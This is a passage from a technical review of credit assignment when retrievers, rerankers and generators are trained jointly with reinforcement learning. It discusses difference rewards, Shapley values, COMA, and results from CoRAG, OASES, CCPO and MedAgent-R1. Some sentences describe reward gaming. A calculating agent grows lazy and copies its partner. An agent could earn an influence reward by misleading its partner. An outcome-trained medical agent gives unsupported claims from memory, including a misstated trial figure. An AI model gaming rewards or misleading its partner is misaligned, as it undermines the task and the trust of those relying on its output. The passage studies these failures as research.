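Pretraining does not always make selection worse. On movie reviews, Yu and colleagues list a selection F1 of 32.2 for a published BERT version of the standard method and 24.1 for their own version with a small network, although the two implementations differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues also found that BERT could outperform the small networks once they changed the method. They used BERT's earlier layers to select words and its later layers to predict, removed irrelevant words along the way, and used the full text to guide the predictor during training.

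A more direct test would adapt the beer-review experiment to retrieval. Researchers could train a pretrained generator on poorly chosen documents, then train it jointly with a reranker and measure how often the reranker learns to choose good ones. None of the retrieval papers discussed so far includes such a test.

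## Which component should get the credit for a right answer?

A right answer may come from well-chosen documents, the generator's existing knowledge, or both. The outcome reward is the same in each case. Credit assignment means estimating how much each component contributed.

### Four outcomes

In an earlier example, the generator answers correctly 80% of the time from a good document set and 30% of the time from a bad one. Suppose the reranker currently picks each set half of the time, so the average reward is 0.55. A right answer then has an advantage of $1 - 0.55 = +0.45$ and a wrong one has −0.55. With a shared reward, both components receive that number:

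| Documents | Answer | Share of attempts | Shared advantage | Reranker's part | Generator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 40% | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Good | Wrong | 10% | −0.55 | +0.25 | −0.80 |
| Bad | Right | 15% | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.70 |
| Bad | Wrong | 35% | −0.55 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The last two columns add up to the shared advantage. The reranker's part is the generator's success rate with the chosen documents minus the overall average (for example, $0.8 - 0.55$). The generator's part is the score of this answer minus the generator's success rate with those same documents.

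In a quarter of attempts, the shared advantage pushes the reranker the wrong way. Training makes it less likely to choose good documents if the generator failed with them, and more likely to choose bad documents if the generator succeeded anyway. The generator's signal always has the right sign, because the reward scores its own answer. But the generator gets no more reward for a right answer from bad documents than for one from good documents, although the first is much harder.

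These errors cancel over many attempts. The average shared advantage for choosing the good set is $0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 0.55 = +0.25$, exactly the reranker's part. But it takes many attempts for the errors to cancel, because only about a quarter of the variance in the shared advantage comes from the reranker's choice. The rest comes from whether the generator happened to answer correctly from the documents it received, which is noise in the reranker's training signal.

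### A valid gradient does not measure contributions

Papers on credit assignment often criticise a shared reward for treating all components alike. That is a fair criticism of it as a measure of contribution, but it does not make the gradient wrong. The probability of drawing document set $D$ and then answer $\hat a$ is $S_\theta(D \mid q)\, G_\phi(\hat a \mid q, D)$. The logarithm of this product is a sum, and each component's parameters appear in only one of its terms. The two gradients are therefore

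$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log S_\theta(D \mid q)\big], \qquad \nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\phi \log G_\phi(\hat a \mid q, D)\big].$$

The same $R$ appears in both, and both are exact on average.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, make this distinction for a model that writes several search queries at once. The shared reward is enough to estimate how to improve the whole set of queries, but it does not determine how much each query contributed, because that depends on what the other queries would have earned without it. Running the full set more often reduces the noise but does not show what those other queries would have earned.

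### Difference rewards and the COMA baseline

A difference reward compares the actual result with the result if one component had done something else:

$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $a$ is the actions of all components, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all except component $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action. If the reranker's default is to pass along no documents, its difference reward is the answer's score with the documents minus the score without them. Zhang, Bi and colleagues used the same comparison to define how useful a single passage is.

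COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), replaces the default action with an average over everything the component might have done:

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward in situation $s$, as estimated by a critic. The formula holds the other agents' actions fixed, which makes sense if all agents act at once. But a generator acts after the reranker, and if its answer stayed fixed, changing the documents would change nothing. One has to hold the generator's policy fixed instead and let it answer again. With that change, the formula gives the last two columns of the table. It also gives the factor $R_d - J$ in the gradient on a document's score.

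Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged if $b$ doesn't depend on the component's own choice. The reranker's probabilities sum to one, so

$$\sum_D b\, \nabla_\theta S_\theta(D \mid q) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this argument to teams of language models and work out when the subtraction reduces noise. It does so only if the baseline is closer than zero to an optimal value, which is a weighted average of the reward. In the four-outcome example, that value is 0.55. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time without documents. The average squared size of the reranker's signal, a measure of its noise, is then:

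| Baseline | Average squared signal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| One sampled answer without documents | 0.52 |
| The exact success rate without documents, 0.30 | 0.31 |
| The average reward, 0.55 | 0.25 |

Comparing against a single answer hardly helps, because that answer's reward also depends on luck. The average reward works best here, and GRPO already estimates it from each group without extra computation.

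Since these baselines leave the average gradient unchanged, they cannot free two components from interlocking, because switching alone still lowers the reward.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards also have trouble dividing credit when components depend on each other. Suppose a system has a default version and a trained version of each component, with these invented average rewards:

| Trained components | Average reward |
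|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Reranker only | 0.30 |
| Generator only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Replacing the trained reranker with its default version lowers the reward from 0.80 to 0.50, so the reranker's difference reward is 0.30. The generator's is $0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$. These add up to 0.80, but training both components gained only 0.60, because each difference includes the 0.20 that appears only when both are trained. Measuring the gain from training each component alone gives 0.10 and 0.30, which leaves out that 0.20.

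The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join. If the reranker joins first, it adds 0.10, and if it joins second, it adds 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The generator adds 0.30 or 0.50, for a value of 0.40. The total is 0.60, as it should be. For $n$ components, with $v(S)$ the reward when only those in the set $S$ are active, the general formula is

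$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \big[v(B_i^{\sigma} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^{\sigma})\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$, and $B_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of components that join before $i$ in that order. The Shapley value is the only credit-assignment rule that always meets a standard set of fairness conditions. Under these conditions, components with equal effects receive equal credit, a component that never changes the result receives none, and the credits add up to the total gain. A component that makes the system worse can receive negative credit.

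The answer still depends on what "inactive" means. If removing the generator leaves no answer at all, the rewards for "neither" and "reranker only" both become zero. The reranker's credit then falls to 0.15 and the generator's rises to 0.65, although neither trained component has changed. A component's credit also depends on its partner. If the trained generator in the original table had learned more facts and scored 0.75 with the default reranker, while the score with both trained stayed at 0.80, the reranker's credit would fall from 0.20 to 0.075, even if it selected the same documents.

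Training on Shapley credit can also change the goal. The reranker cannot affect the terms that leave it out, so maximising its Shapley value means maximising the average of two rewards, one with the default generator and one with the trained generator. An update that raised the reward with the default generator by 0.10 and lowered the reward with the trained generator by 0.05 would increase the reranker's credit but make the actual system worse.

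*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to assign credit for successful attempts and a different rule for failures. One existing method for training a single model finds the first mistake and marks every later step as invalid. In a team, that would penalise an agent for trying to repair another agent's mistake. For example, it would penalise a generator for rejecting a misleading passage. The paper instead proposes penalising the harmful step and rewarding the attempted repair. It reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would work.

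### Lazy agents

Training on a shared reward can leave one agent doing almost all the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system for solving maths problems in which one agent plans and monitors the solution and another carries out the calculations. Both agents use the same language model with different prompts. They take turns, and every turn receives the same training signal, based on the final answer. After training, the calculating agent often wrote nothing or repeated the planner's text, behaviour the paper calls lazy.

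The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's output and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it.

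Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. The multi-turn version of GRPO that ReMA used averages over the turns in each attempt, so it divides each turn's update by the number of turns, $T$. Suppose two attempts earn the same positive advantage, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the short attempt more, unless the long one's undivided update is at least twice as large. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied outputs tended to have fewer turns, so they benefited from this weighting.

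The paper also argues that the short attempt has an advantage when both attempts fail, because training penalises it less. But the formula implies a larger penalty for the short attempt, because it divides by a smaller number. The bias toward short attempts can therefore explain laziness only when attempts succeed.

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

1. It removes the division by $T$.
2. It adds a reward for influence on the next step. Because a single measurement is unreliable, it averages the influence of similar steps from different attempts.
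3. It lets the calculating agent discard its earlier outputs and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those outputs makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

The average accuracies on seven maths benchmarks were:

| Model size | One agent with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

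ReMA did worse than a single agent, and Dr. MAMR did better than both. The paper tests the three parts on four of the benchmarks with the 7B model. The full method averaged 50.0%, compared with 45.0% when it kept the division by $T$, 43.6% without the influence reward and 47.2% without restarts. These averages are rough because one of the four benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by 0.8 points. In principle, an agent could also earn the influence reward by misleading its partner, because the reward does not depend on whether the influence was good.

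A pipeline with one reranking step and one answer always has the same number of turns, so this bias cannot arise there. It could arise in a search agent that decides how often to search, if its training objective averages over turns.

### Removing an agent to measure its contribution

Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, uses difference rewards more directly. A Thinker writes reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each attempt, the system also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's reward is based on the difference between the scores of the two answers. This setup resembles retrieval, where the generator can answer with or without the documents.

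The Solver can't have the same kind of difference reward, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. Instead, its reward combines two scores, one for its answer when it sees the Thinker's text and one for its answer when it doesn't. The score with the text counts for more if the Thinker has usually helped in the past.

Under GRPO training, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five benchmarks. It raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models. Results on the other benchmarks varied widely. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.0% with one model and fell from 57.5% to 45.0% with another. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not equalise the amount of computation, so they advise caution about small differences.

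It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better credit for the Thinker. The theoretical argument compares a difference reward with a shared reward that has no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. If $b$ is the Solver's fixed success rate on a question without the Thinker, it cancels out:

$$(R_j - b) - \text{mean}(R - b) = R_j - \text{mean}(R).$$

CCPO samples a new Solver-only answer for each attempt, so the cancellation is not exact, but the remainder is mostly sampling noise. The improvement may come more from the Solver's new reward or from how CCPO rescales the scores.

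Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) found that a shared reward worked better when they trained four agents to describe chest X-rays (*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*). Three of the agents each examine one region (left, right or central), and the fourth combines their findings into a report. The agents start from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model but have separate parameters. The shared reward measures how well the report's diagnoses, factual details and wording match a reference report.

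For comparison, the researchers gave each regional agent a difference reward. They removed its findings, had the fourth agent write a new report, and subtracted the new report's score from the original one. The fourth agent kept the shared reward. On three clinical measures, the results were:

| Dataset | Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Shared | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
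| MIMIC-CXR | Difference | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 |
| IU X-ray | Shared | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |
| IU X-ray | Difference | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |

The difference reward also did worse on all four measures of wording in both datasets. Baba and colleagues suggest that the comparison measured both the missing agent's contribution and how well the fourth agent could write from an incomplete set of findings, which it never receives in normal use. The missing agent seems to have contributed little if the fourth agent compensates well, and a lot if the unfamiliar input confuses it.

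They did not test this explanation, and it accounts for the size of the credit better than the direction of learning. Because the new report does not depend on what the removed agent wrote, its score is a valid baseline, and subtracting it should not change the average gradient, however well the fourth agent compensates. A more likely problem is the extra noise from writing and scoring another report each time.

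The same method is also part of SHARP, a more successful system for web search from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). In SHARP, a planner assigns subtasks to workers. The name refers to Shapley values, but SHARP removes only one worker at a time, so it calculates difference rewards. The planner receives a share of the workers' average positive credit. All agents also receive the shared reward and a reward for valid tool calls. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best system with only a shared reward. Because SHARP also adds the tool reward, the 1.75-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment.

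Methods that assign credit to individual messages in this way are still rare. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found only one in a selection of 84 papers, systems and benchmarks.

### Dividing credit among search queries

Shapley values are easier to apply to several search queries than to a reranker and a generator, because the search still works with any subset of the queries. Cheng and colleagues tested this in an advertising system. A language model writes five queries for each user request, each query retrieves some ads, and the system merges the results before an auction decides which ads to send. Only the whole set of queries receives a reward.

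The value of different queries often overlaps. Suppose there is room for one ad, and the best ads from two queries are worth 10 and 9. Crediting each query with what it would earn alone gives a total of 19, but together they earn only 10. Crediting each with the value lost when it is removed gives 1 and 0. Shapley values split the 10 into 5.5 and 4.5. In an audit of 1,200 requests, 64.4% of query pairs were worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and 7.4% were worth more.

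With four or more queries, Shapley values depend on the value of every subset, including those between the single queries and the full set with one query removed. CASI therefore scores all 31 non-empty subsets of its five queries. It retrieves the ads for each query once, stores them, and has a fixed evaluator estimate the value of each combination. It then adds each query's relative credit to the shared advantage, constraining the adjustments to be small and sum to zero.

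Cheng and colleagues trained five models with each method and measured the value of their queries by replaying the auction on 1,000 new requests:

| Training | Average value | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.32 | – |
| Shared reward | 43.30 | 4.70 |
| Credit for each query alone | 55.00 | 4.00 |
| Shapley credit (CASI) | 66.70 | 3.40 |

This is strong evidence that the division of credit can matter, since only Shapley credit improved on the starting model. However, noise in the shared reward may not fully explain why it did so badly. Training used the evaluator's estimates, while the test used the replayed auction. A valid gradient for the estimates can still lead to worse auctions if the two disagree. The evaluator agreed with the auction only 59% of the time on whether adding a query to a set raised or lowered the set's value.

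The advantage of Shapley credit also depended on the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues compared each method's credits with Shapley values from the replayed auctions, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. With the training evaluator, CASI's median similarity was 0.424, compared with 0.388 for crediting each query alone. With a second evaluator, which reran the ad ranking for every subset, the two were almost equal, at 0.601 and 0.603. They did not train any models with the second evaluator, so it is unknown whether CASI would still have produced better queries. In a live test of CASI, they measured a 3.51% increase in value to advertisers over the company's existing system, but the test did not include another way of assigning credit.

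The same calculation could help assign credit to documents. In the earlier example, EMDR² made the *Jaws* passage less likely to be retrieved. The probability of the right answer was 0.1 with that passage alone, 0.4 with the Spielberg passage alone and 0.9 with both. If the probability with no passage is 0.05, the Shapley values are 0.275 for the *Jaws* passage and 0.575 for the Spielberg passage. Both are positive, and the *Jaws* passage gets credit for what it adds to the Spielberg passage. The drawback is that the number of subsets doubles with every additional document.

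### Rewards during a search

A search agent also has to divide credit over time, because an early search may help only after several more steps. CoSearch supplements the final score with a relevance score, and CoRAG uses labels on documents. Another solution is to measure how much closer each search brings the agent to the right answer, as M-ASK does with its provisional answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, use a similar reward:

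$$r_t = \alpha\,(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the F1 score of an answer written from what the agent has found after search $t$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. The agent also receives the score of its final answer, $\gamma_{\text{out}}$. As in M-ASK, the intermediate scores cancel over the $T$ searches, so the total is

$$\gamma_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,(\gamma_T - \gamma_0).$$

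The agent's searches cannot change $\gamma_0$, the score before any search, so the agent gains nothing by first lowering the score and then restoring it.

In one example, the question is when the director of the film *The Opposite of Sex* was born. Before searching, the model guesses "April 20, 1962". The first search finds the director's name, Don Roos, and the model now guesses "April 14, 1950". The second search finds the correct date, April 14, 1955. The three F1 scores are 0.333, 0.667 and 1, so both searches receive a reward of about 0.17. The first search deserves credit for finding the name, but it gets that credit because the model's next guess happened to share more words with the correct date. With exact match, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1, and only the second search would receive an immediate reward.

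These rewards depend on the quality of the model that writes the provisional answers. A fixed evaluator can go out of date as training changes how the agent searches and reasons, because it must then answer from unfamiliar material. Using the current agent as the evaluator does not necessarily help. In one case, an agent trained only to search found that a White House hall was first used as a reception room, and its final answer was correct. But when asked for a provisional answer from the same evidence, it wrote "2,161,000", a number from an example in its prompt, so the successful search received no intermediate reward.

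OASES trains one model both to search and to write the provisional answers. The paper compares this with several alternatives, using F1 scores:

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASES | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |
| Fixed 7B evaluator | 57.65 | 57.93 | 27.88 |
| Fixed GPT-4o evaluator | 57.38 | 58.82 | 28.24 |
| Current agent as evaluator, not trained for it | 57.16 | 57.81 | 27.46 |
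| Training on provisional answers, no intermediate rewards | 58.80 | 58.64 | 27.62 |
| Neither | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, intermediate rewards from any of the paper's four fixed evaluators gave worse results than no intermediate rewards. One of the four was GPT-4o, so a stronger model did not solve the problem. Being out of date cannot be the only cause, because the current agent did about as badly as an evaluator when it had not been trained for that role. The evaluator needs to be both up to date and good at answering from incomplete evidence.

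The differences are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them. The paper reports an F1 of 58.14 for OASES on 2WikiMultihopQA in its main results, but 59.69 in the ablation for what should be the same system. This 1.55-point gap is nearly as large as OASES's 1.69-point lead over the version with neither addition on that dataset.

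## What happens when the generator learns to make up for poor retrieval?

A generator can raise the shared reward by learning to answer correctly even from poor documents. This improves the system's answers, but it also reduces the difference that better documents make, and the retriever learns only from that difference.

### Better answers, weaker training

In the earlier three-document example, the retriever picks Documents 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradient on each document's score is $\pi_d(R_d - J)$. Suppose the generator then improves with every document:

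| | Rewards with Documents 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward $J$ | Gradient on Document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.36) = 0.132 |
| After | 0.75, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.78) = 0.021 |

Document 2 is still the best choice, and the generator uses it slightly better than before. But the generator has improved far more with the other two, so the push toward Document 2 falls to about a sixth of its original strength. Estimating that push with a typical error of 10% of its size now takes about 7,000 sampled answers instead of 260.

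This works well on the training questions. The average reward rises by 0.42, and a retriever that always picked Document 2 would add only another 0.07. But poor retrieval matters again when the generator can no longer make up for it. For example, a generator that answers from memory will fail on facts that have changed since its training. The rewards on such questions could be close to the original ones, which would mean about 0.36 for the retriever's current choices and 0.80 for Document 2.

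When the generator compensates for poor retrieval, choosing better documents still raises the reward, but too little for training to progress quickly. In interlocking, by contrast, changing one component alone lowers the reward.

### Substitutes and complements

Two components are substitutes if improving one reduces the gain from improving the other, and complements if it increases that gain. Let $v_{ij}$ be the reward with reranker $i$ and generator $j$, where 0 is the original version and 1 the trained one. The interaction is the trained reranker's gain with the trained generator, minus its gain with the original generator:

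$$I = (v_{11} - v_{01}) - (v_{10} - v_{00}).$$

A positive interaction means that the components are complements, and a negative one means that they are substitutes.

Training the generator can strengthen or weaken the reranker's incentive to choose good documents. In the earlier example, the generator succeeded 80% of the time with the good document set and 30% with the bad one, so the reranker's incentive was the difference, 0.5. If the generator improves to 90% with the good set, the incentive rises to 0.6. If it instead improves to 60% with the bad set, the incentive falls to 0.2.

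The reranker's current behaviour affects which of these improvements pays more. If it picks the good set with probability $p$, then

$$J = p\,R_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial R_{\text{good}}} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial R_{\text{bad}}} = 1-p.$$

With $p = 0.2$, a small improvement with bad documents adds four times as much to the expected reward as the same improvement with good ones. If both are equally easy to learn, the gap between $R_{\text{good}}$ and $R_{\text{bad}}$ shrinks when $p$ is below one half and grows when it is above. Training with a poor reranker therefore tends to produce a generator that depends less on having a good one. In practice, the two kinds of improvement partly overlap. Memorising a fact can help with both sets, but learning to find an answer in a long passage helps mainly with the good set.

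### How CoRAG trains its two models

MMOA-RAG suggests that its selector mattered so little because the generator compensated for it, but its roles share one set of parameters. CoRAG, from Song and colleagues, gives clearer evidence because it uses two separate models. It trains a reranker, BGE-reranker-v2-m3, together with a generator, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, on more than 10,000 short factual questions from PopQA.

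Both models learn from the same reward, which is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The generator uses GRPO in the usual way. For the reranker, the system turns successes and failures into labels for documents:

1. The reranker scores the candidates, and the generator answers from the one with the highest score.
2. The system records whether the answer was right and calculates the document's average success, $\bar l$, over past training iterations.
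3. It gives the document a positive label with probability $\alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,\bar l$ and a negative label otherwise, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.5. This leaves some chance of either label, because a few results may be misleading.
4. It trains the reranker to score every positive document $i$ above every negative document $j$ by at least a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \max\big(0,\; s_j^- - s_i^+ + \gamma\big).$$

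Song and colleagues chose this loss because applying GRPO directly to such noisy labels gave high-variance updates. They acknowledge that it is not strictly equivalent to GRPO.

Compensation weakens this loss as much as it weakens the gradient. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the rewards from the three-document example, Documents 1 and 2 receive positive labels with probabilities 0.26 and 0.74 before compensation. The labels rank Document 2 above Document 1 55% of the time and the reverse 7% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. After compensation, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.78, and the difference falls to 8 points (23% against 15%), again a sixth of the original. The weakening is delayed because $\bar l$ still includes results from earlier versions of the generator.

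### CoRAG's results

Accuracy below is the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer. All four systems use the same 8-billion-parameter language model. InstructRAG trains a generator to explain how the documents lead to the answer.

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no documents | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 |
| Untrained, with documents | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 |
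| InstructRAG | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 |
| CoRAG | 71.2 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 58.2 |

CoRAG beat InstructRAG by 1.0 to 6.7 points, although InstructRAG trained separately on each dataset and CoRAG trained only on PopQA. A version of InstructRAG that uses a 70-billion-parameter model with prompting and no training scored slightly higher than CoRAG on TriviaQA, at 81.2. CoRAG's accuracy on PopQA and Natural Questions rose as the number of documents increased from one to five, while InstructRAG's accuracy on PopQA fell from 66.19% with three documents to 64.83% with five.

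CoRAG's results were weaker on ASQA, which has ambiguous questions whose answers draw on several sources. It scored 45.8 for correctness, against 47.6 for InstructRAG. It trailed by much more on citation precision (54.9 against 65.7) and citation recall (48.9 against 70.5). Song and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difference between ASQA and the single-answer questions used in training.

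The ASQA scores are also consistent with a generator that relies less on its documents. The untrained model with documents was less often correct than CoRAG (40.0), but its citation recall was higher (66.4). The outcome reward doesn't include citations, so training may have improved the answers while weakening their link to the evidence. But training on short answers could also have made the model worse at citing.

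### Swapping the trained parts

To find out which component had improved, Song and colleagues replaced each trained model with its original version at test time. Together with the full system, this gives a two-by-two design:

| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.83 | 63.21 | 74.97 | 49.72 |
| Trained | Original | 66.26 | 62.46 | 75.00 | 50.00 |
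| Original | Trained | 70.12 | 69.77 | 80.76 | 56.05 |
| Trained | Trained | 71.26 | 72.49 | 81.00 | 58.26 |

Most of the improvement came from the generator, which added 4.3 to 6.6 points even with the original reranker. The trained reranker's contribution depended on its partner:

| Dataset | Gain with original generator | Gain with trained generator | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −0.75 | +2.72 | 3.47 |
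| 2WikiMultihopQA | +0.28 | +2.21 | 1.93 |
| PopQA | +0.43 | +1.14 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | +0.03 | +0.24 | 0.21 |

The interaction is positive on all four datasets, so the finished retriever and generator complement each other, but the evidence is moderately strong on only two. If the four scores for a dataset had independent sampling errors, the standard error of the interaction would be about 1.6 points on Natural Questions, 0.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 2.5 on PopQA and 0.8 on TriviaQA. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because every retriever-generator pair answered the same questions.

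These estimates don't account for variation between training runs, and Song and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. On Natural Questions, what appears to be the same original pair scores 63.21 in the swap experiment and 64.65 in a separate test of document order. This 1.44-point gap is larger than the trained reranker's apparent loss of 0.75 points.

### Did the generator hold the reranker back?

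Song and colleagues suggest that the trained generator did well even with a poor ranking, which weakened the pressure on the reranker to improve. As further evidence, they paired the trained reranker with generators from InstructRAG and Self-RAG. The reranker usually helped only slightly and sometimes made the results worse.

The small gains from the reranker fit this explanation but do not prove it. If training had made the choice of documents unimportant to the generator, the trained generator should have gained less from a better reranker than the original did, but it gained more. The explanation could still be right, because this result compares only two finished rerankers, while the training signal depends on every document choice tried during training. The trained generator may also work especially well with the documents that its own reranker ranks highly.

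Another experiment gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Song and colleagues trained the reranker alone on relevance labels from a language model and tested it with the original generator. Accuracy was 66.19% on PopQA, 62.71% on Natural Questions, 75.57% on TriviaQA and 49.36% on 2WikiMultihopQA, each within a point of the original reranker and generator. The generator was not being trained, so compensation cannot explain the lack of improvement. The original reranker may have had little room to improve. A better control would train the reranker on the answer reward with the generator frozen, but the published experiments do not include one.

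The generator's results are also hard to explain. Song and colleagues trained the generator alone with GRPO, and it reached 63.37% accuracy on Natural Questions, hardly better than the original reranker and generator. The jointly trained generator reached 69.77% with the same original reranker. If the reranker barely improved during joint training, better documents are unlikely to explain the difference.

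Several features of the training make it difficult to isolate compensation:

- The language model also supplied rough relevance labels early in joint training, so the reranker did not learn from the shared reward alone.
- Training used one document per question, but testing used three, or seven on 2WikiMultihopQA. A single document makes credit clear, but the reranker never learns which documents work well together. At test time, the generator can also find a good document that the reranker placed second or third.
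- The prompt tells the generator to answer from general knowledge if no document helps, which openly permits compensation. However, the original model could answer only 22.8% of PopQA questions without documents, so memory alone would not have earned much reward in training.
- The lenient reward accepts a response that lists several possibilities.

The lenient reward does not seem to have distorted the comparison with InstructRAG. When GPT-4o judged the PopQA responses instead, CoRAG's accuracy fell from 71.26% to 65.90%, and InstructRAG's fell by the same 5.36 points.

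### When tolerance is useful

A generator that can handle bad retrieval is useful because every retriever sometimes fails. To test for this ability, Song and colleagues shuffled the retrieved documents before passing them to the generator. On Natural Questions, CoRAG's accuracy fell from 72.46% to 72.10%, while InstructRAG's fell from 64.45% to 61.49%. On PopQA, shuffling lowered both systems' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

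CoRAG is therefore less sensitive to the order of its documents. But shuffling doesn't change the documents, so a generator could pass this test either by reading all of them carefully or by ignoring them.

*Rethinking the Reranker* deliberately trains the generator to tolerate imperfect evidence from a frozen selector. The generator is rewarded for answering correctly and for citing a moderate number of the supplied documents, which discourages it from ignoring them altogether. Because the selector has already finished training, the generator's tolerance can't slow the selector's learning.

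A generator that makes up for poor retrieval could still make later retrieval upgrades less worthwhile. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in CoRAG, a generator that is less sensitive to ranking may also benefit less from a better reranker.

### Telling robustness from neglect

Accuracy with ordinary retrieval cannot distinguish a generator that reads imperfect documents well from one that hardly uses them. Researchers can change the documents and compare the results:

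| Test | Robust use of documents | Neglect of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all documents | Accuracy falls on questions that memory cannot answer | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Substitute irrelevant documents | Accuracy falls to about the level without documents | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Alter the key fact in a document | The answer follows the new fact | The answer stays the same |
| Supply the best available (oracle) documents | Accuracy rises | Accuracy hardly changes |
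| Track retrieval quality during training | It rises with the reward, if it had room to improve | It stalls or falls while the reward rises |

No single test is conclusive. If the score falls only slightly when the documents are removed, the questions may just have been easy to answer from memory, and a good reader should ignore irrelevant documents anyway. An oracle test is informative only if the ordinary retriever leaves room for improvement. In CoSearch, oracle ranking still raised the agent's score, so joint training had not made the ranking unimportant.

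Song and colleagues did not publish results for the trained generator when it was given irrelevant documents or no documents. For a jointly trained pair, the most direct test would be to give every saved version of the generator the same good and bad documents. If accuracy rises faster over training with the bad documents than with the good ones, the extra reward the reranker gets for choosing good documents is shrinking.

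### Removing and replacing the evidence

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, ran two of these tests on search agents that answer medical exam questions. The agents use a fixed retriever, and one 7-billion-parameter model both writes the queries and answers. After supervised training, Chen and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, using either the outcome reward alone or a reward that also required evidence. With the evidence reward, a right answer earned credit only if the cited documents supported every claim in the explanation. The accuracies were:

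| Training | Normal documents | Irrelevant documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.64 | 61.25 | 57.88 |
| Outcome reward | 74.56 | 69.38 | 67.75 |
| Evidence reward | 75.12 | 58.50 | 54.63 |

Outcome training raised accuracy by 4.9 points with normal documents but by 9.9 points without any. The accuracy gained from having documents therefore fell from 11.8 points to 6.8, as expected if the generator had learned to make up for poor retrieval. With the evidence reward, that gain rose to 20.5 points.

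The outcome-trained agent was also the most robust. When retrieval failed completely, it scored 13 points higher than the agent trained on the evidence reward, and the two were almost equal with normal documents. However, its explanations were less well supported. The share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% after supervised training to 31.8% after outcome training, and fell to 4.7% with the evidence reward. In one case, the outcome-trained agent recommended an appropriate diabetes drug but stated from memory that it reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths.

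Support for the explanations fell steadily during outcome training, and a 14-billion-parameter model showed the same problem. The accuracy comparison needs some caution because the document tests used 800 questions, while the scores with normal documents match those for the full benchmarks.

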